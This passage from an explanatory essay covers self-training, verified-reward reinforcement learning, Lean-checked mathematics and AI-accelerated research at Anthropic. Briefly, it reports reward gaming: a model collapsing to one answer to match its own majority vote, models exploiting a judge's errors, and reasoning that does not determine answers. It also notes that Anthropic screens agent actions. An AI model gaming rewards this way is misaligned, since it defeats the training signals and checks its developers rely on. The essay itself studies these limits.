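### How self-training stalls or goes wrong

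Training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse. On average, the model's probabilities stay the same, but each round loses some rare answers by chance. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 100 samples, and once it is lost, nothing in the data brings it back. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this loss in language models trained on text from earlier models. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations became much worse. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text and adding the new text to it avoids most of the damage.

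Training on majority votes can work for longer before failing abruptly. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded models for agreeing with their own most common answer. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but with enough training accuracy collapsed. A model that gives the same answer to every question always matches its own majority, so it earns the full reward without doing the work, much as Eurisko's rule H59 did.

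A verifier prevents that shortcut, but training can still saturate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but its accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 72 per cent. Over the run, problems that the model already solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent of the training by weight, so most of the training was going to problems from which the model had little left to learn.

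### Whether verified rewards extend what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning with verified rewards is the method behind the reasoning models that AI companies began releasing in 2024. A common version, GRPO, has the model answer a problem several times, scores each answer 1 if right or 0 if wrong, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. Even if it solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, all eight answers will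 be wrong in 92 per cent of groups.

Researchers look for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

The sceptical case began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few tries, but worse when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell. For 24 of 25 problems that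 the base model solved but seldom got right, at least one answer had sound reasoning, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation.

Several 2026 results fit this account. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a trained model that became more accurate on the first try but solved fewer problems within 64 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that its base model solved all of them within 64 tries. Much longer training did bring a modest gain in reasoning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue that training sharpens existing abilities, but in their experiment the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 2.4 percentage points. They take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the rise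 is equally consistent with training having slightly extended what the model could do.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) questioned the evidence for the crossovers. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one clearly went from ahead of its base model to behind it, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for its trained version.

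Yang then used a longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with any of the other test sets. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters still fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 tries, but two with 7 billion did not. In four GRPO runs from one small base model, the trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096.

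The losses came from 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve. On these, training had made the model give the same wrong answer repeatedly. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, so sharpening does not simply raise success on easy problems by lowering it on hard ones.

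Chen and colleagues argue that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training. The model also lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain in the overall figures. In another test, they trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts. Their version of the method gives wrong answers a negative score even when all eight are wrong, so it can push the model away from its usual mistakes. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

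Their finished method, BBG, concentrates on such problems. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved 19 within 256 tries, while the base model solved 16. On another benchmark, the share of problems solved within 256 tries did not change.

| Training | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 64.5% to 77.5% | 96.2% to 93.0%, *k* = 256 |
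| BBG (Chen and colleagues) | AIME 2025 | 7.4% to 9.9% | 53.3% to 63.3%, *k* = 256 |
| Verified rewards (*What Broke & Why*) | Qwen3-14B evaluation | Up 2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3%, *k* = 64 |
| Verified rewards (Bangera and Gupta) | GSM8K | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9%, *k* = 256 |

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving it on each try, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Raising that success rate to one in two would count as sharpening in theory, but it would look like a new ability to anyone using the model.

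Sharpening can also help a model solve problems with more steps than it could handle before. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the whole chain about once in 1,000 tries. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and problems that used to yield no correct answers begin to yield some that can be used for training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar effect, with a limit. Models that had learned one reasoning strategy on problems of two to five steps improved through reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, then levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent. Models that had learned two strategies did better because training could select the right one for each problem, but it did not produce a new strategy.

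The evidence suggests that standard training with verified rewards mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and that its side effects often cancel the small extensions it makes to the range of problems they can solve. This evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so it is a weak guide to where the much larger systems of 2026 would level off. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats keeping rare solutions, making solutions reliable and discovering new ones as different operations, with discovery requiring something more, such as search, tools or a teacher.

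The benefit of a teacher is the easiest of these to demonstrate. Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from outside the models, much as Lenat's new slots came from outside his program.

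### Models that write their own problems

A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of problems, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model both writes and solves problems about short programs. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks answers by running the code, so nobody has to supply problems or answers.

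The reward for writing a problem depends on how hard the solver finds it. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the problem earns 0.75. It earns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. The difficulty can therefore rise with the solver's ability. The system performed well on standard coding and mathematics tests it had not trained on.

This meets Haase's closure condition, since each improved model writes the next problems. But the reward measures only whether a problem is difficult to the right degree. Tracing a long, pointless program by hand could earn as much reward as discovering a useful algorithm. AM's rules about interestingness were unreliable, but they were at least meant to measure whether a concept was worth having.

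R-Zero, a successor from the same year, extended the idea to mathematics questions without a code runner. One model writes questions that split another model's answers about evenly, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The questions got harder over three rounds, which made these answers less reliable. The share that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) keep the original problems and have the model divide each into smaller goals that it can check. Partial solutions then earn some credit, and the search can combine pieces of different attempts, much as genetic programming does. The researchers chose tasks on which correct attempts were too rare for ordinary training. On questions that require combining several facts, training a small model with GRPO lowered its accuracy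 from 4.0 to 2.1 per cent, while training on the results of the evolutionary search improved accuracy. Combining pieces of attempts lets the model reach answers it would rarely write in one pass, but many of the smaller goals need their own judge.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

AM had no way to prove its conjectures, so it could only collect examples and rate the conjectures with its rules about interestingness. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules. A model can't get an invalid proof accepted through confident wording or repetition, so Lean's checks are about as good a grounded evaluation signal as anyone has.

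Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on feedback from Lean, a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean's formal language. During the competition it generated variations of the problems and trained on its own proofs of those variations until it could prove the originals. It therefore had a verifier that accepted only valid proofs and a supply of practice problems, but its goal came from the contest.

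Two years later, AI was proving conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. The model found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day.

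Here Lean certified an argument that already existed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same sequence, in which a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI says that an earlier model, which disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, was a general-purpose reasoner not trained specifically for mathematics. These successes show the value of a strong check on results, but they do not show how much of the models' ability came from training on Lean's verdicts.

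Under the sharpening account, a model can still find solutions that no person knows. Training makes the model's existing solutions more likely, and these can include a proof that no mathematician has ever thought of but that has some tiny probability under the base model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison showing whether the base model behind the local smoothing proof would have found it in a billion tries.

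A checker is most valuable when success is rare. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on 6 October, gave results on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. It completely solved 63 per cent of those 372, or roughly 234 problems, which is 6 per cent of the total. If every failed attempt had produced a plausible false proof, a judge that accepted 5 per cent of the false proofs would have let through about 188, nearly as many as the correct ones.

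Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the 372 results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the other results "could have issues". Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

Lean also leaves some of the judging to people. It checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement expresses the original problem. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, almost any theorem about them is easy to prove. A proof can also be valid without being illuminating. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher complains that one of the model's papers introduces its crucial idea deep in the text without explanation, and that the Lean proof brings no understanding.

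### Choosing the questions

Unlike AM, the models of 2026 can prove their answers, but people have mostly chosen the questions for them, while AM chose its own. Thirty-five years of work had shown why the local smoothing conjecture mattered, and OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems for the October release. At an OpenAI event in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen said that AI helps most where verification is strong, while research at the frontier still depends on human judgement and careful choice of goals. Anthropic (2026) likewise argued that evaluation will have to move from solving problems to working out which problems to solve.

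A model could learn some of this from feedback. It might earn credit for a lemma that shortens many later proofs, and Lean could confirm those proofs. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm similarly rewarded early changes for later benefits. But such a measure would favour ideas that help with problems already on the list, and the value of a new field of mathematics may not appear for decades.

Outside mathematics and programming, even the answers are hard to check. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that training with verified rewards struggles in complex, open-ended subjects. Developers can train a second model to judge the answers, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that the first model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers did not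 ensure that a model's answers depended on its written reasoning, or that another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. It tested the first by cutting the reasoning short. A model can therefore get better at reaching right answers without producing reasoning that anyone could use to check its answers to unsolved questions.

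## AI systems used to speed up AI research

AI companies now use their models to write training code, set up experiments and analyse the results. They use this work to train successors, which then take over the same jobs. This process replaces the language model itself, whereas agents that rewrite only their own scaffolds leave it unchanged. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

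### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most detailed outside measurement of such a loop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

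The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

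With only public models, the data could also fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. By METR's estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,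 2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see the benchmark analysis, but they have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case that AI caused the acceleration.

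Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put the factor just below 2 and said the real one could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" another threshold, which applies when it observes or expects AI to double its earlier pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

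### Code written, work led and progress made

By July 2026, AI was writing almost all of Anthropic's code, according to METR's Thomas Kwa (2026). That does not show whether the company produced more than before. Claude's share would be 90 per cent if it wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines a team used to write each day, which would save some typing but leave the team's output unchanged. The share would be the same if people still wrote 1,000 lines and Claude added 9,000, which would raise output tenfold.

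In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimated that this increase multiplied researchers' output by about 2.8, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI gave no help with the other half. In a standard economic model, their output then grows with the square root of the amount of code.

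Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held constant, 2.8 times the researcher output gives only about 1.8 times the pace. The table applies the same steps to two other figures. The first uses Kwa's rough estimate that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. The last is roughly Kwa's estimate of code output by the end of June, assuming exponential growth.

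| Increase in useful code | Increase in researcher output | Increase in pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

The figures in all three rows could be too high, because when code takes almost no effort to get, people ask for things they would never have written themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a display of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Such code may be nice to have, but it adds little to the research.

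In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic estimated that share at 26 per cent in August, up from 1 per cent in March. AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit, developed the scale used for these estimates, but Anthropic reported its own results. The figures also measure work rather than progress, and a quarter of the work can produce much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

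People's impressions of their own speed are even less reliable. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Current models are much better, but surveys can still mislead. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

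In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This could be true even if the company's overall pace has only doubled. Suppose a researcher's own work used to take up half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments took up the other half. Making the researcher 12 times faster cuts the total time to 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54 per cent of what it was, so the project goes about 1.85 times as fast.

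Cotra reached a similar figure by working out how much labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. She settled on roughly ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Under Kwa's formula, doubling the pace of research takes only 3.5 times the researcher output, so the answer depends heavily on how research is modelled.

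### The part people still play

The symbolic programs were supposed to keep improving without outside repair, and by that standard no laboratory has a self-improving AI. People at Anthropic choose the goals, buy the computing power and decide which models to train. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

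Claude helps to write the code that trains its successor, and the successor is better at the same work. Eurisko, by contrast, could not rewrite its control loop without introducing bugs. If the system is taken to be the whole laboratory, including its staff and computers, its improvements make further improvements possible. But this was also true of laboratories before AI did any of the work, so the question is how much of the improvement now depends on the model.

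Using METR's rough figures, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 without AI, a loss of 40 per cent, which happens to be the share of credit Lenat gave Eurisko for its tournament win. Removing the people instead would probably cut the pace almost to zero, not by the remaining 60 per cent, since nobody has shown that the models could run the whole process alone. When both are necessary, the losses from removing each can add up to far more than 100 per cent, so any split of the credit, including Lenat's, is partly arbitrary.

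People also check these systems differently from how Lenat checked Eurisko. He could go through its results each morning and delete bad rules. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 370 a second, so people could read only a tiny fraction of them. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. This screening can stop a harmful action, but it does not establish whether an experiment was worth running.

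In April, an Anthropic document on its Mythos Preview model said that most of the acceleration was in engineering, not research judgement. In an example consistent with this, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. There, AI mainly increased the number of trials. A person still had to decide which ideas to test and what the results meant, as Lenat did when he found out why H59 had such a high rating.

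### Whether the acceleration will continue

Using AI to speed up AI research produces compounding acceleration only if each advance raises the speed of research again. If AI makes research twice as fast and the factor then stays at 2, progress that would have taken ten years takes five, but research does not keep accelerating.

Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and each step, equal to a year of progress at the old rate, raises the pace by 50 per cent. The first step takes six months, the second takes four, and the third takes less than three. However many steps follow, the total time never exceeds 18 months. If each step raises the pace by only 10 per cent, the limit is five and a half years. No real process could fit unlimited progress into a fixed time, so the gain per step must eventually shrink. People disagree about how far AI will get before that happens. Cotra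 calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Supporters of this view can cite METR, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Kwa also estimates that computing power triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast even if researchers got no faster. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the projection extrapolates from a rise over only about five months, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

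Forecasters have also been too cautious before. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose each year's worth of progress takes 40 per cent more labour than the last, and that hiring used to supply the increase. At double the pace, two years' worth of progress happens in one, so the labour required grows by 96 per cent a year (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). If hiring continues to supply 40 per cent, the help from AI also has to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep the pace at double. A fixed amount of AI help would speed up progress only temporarily, so a lasting acceleration would suggest that the help is growing.

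The need to run experiments could impose a firmer limit. Greenblatt's formula lets extra labour make up for scarce computing power without limit, so 100 times the researcher output would raise the pace nearly 13 times. That is implausible if some ideas can only be tested in large training runs, which take weeks however quickly someone writes the code. Kwa shows that the rise in code output rules out a strict bottleneck in researchers' other tasks, because under such a bottleneck code output could at most have doubled. His result does not apply to computing power, because he compared coding only with other human work.

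Testing can also fall behind new ideas. Brinsa points out that setting up an experiment faster does not help much if the experiment then has to queue for a training run. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 ideas a month and test 9, and now produces 20 and tests 12. It gets a third more results, but its backlog of untested ideas grows by 8 a month instead of 1.

Automatic scoring helps because AI laboratories can run many of their experiments on computers without anyone having to judge each result. But the scores are becoming less useful. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models solve too many of the problems for their scores to distinguish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

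Poor measurement could slow the loop or conceal a slowdown. If a change improves a model by 1 per cent and the test has a margin of error of 3 points, researchers need many more runs to tell whether to keep it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. It does not cover choosing a research direction, because researchers may not know for months whether they chose well. A model could get much better at everything the benchmarks cover and still depend on people to choose research directions.
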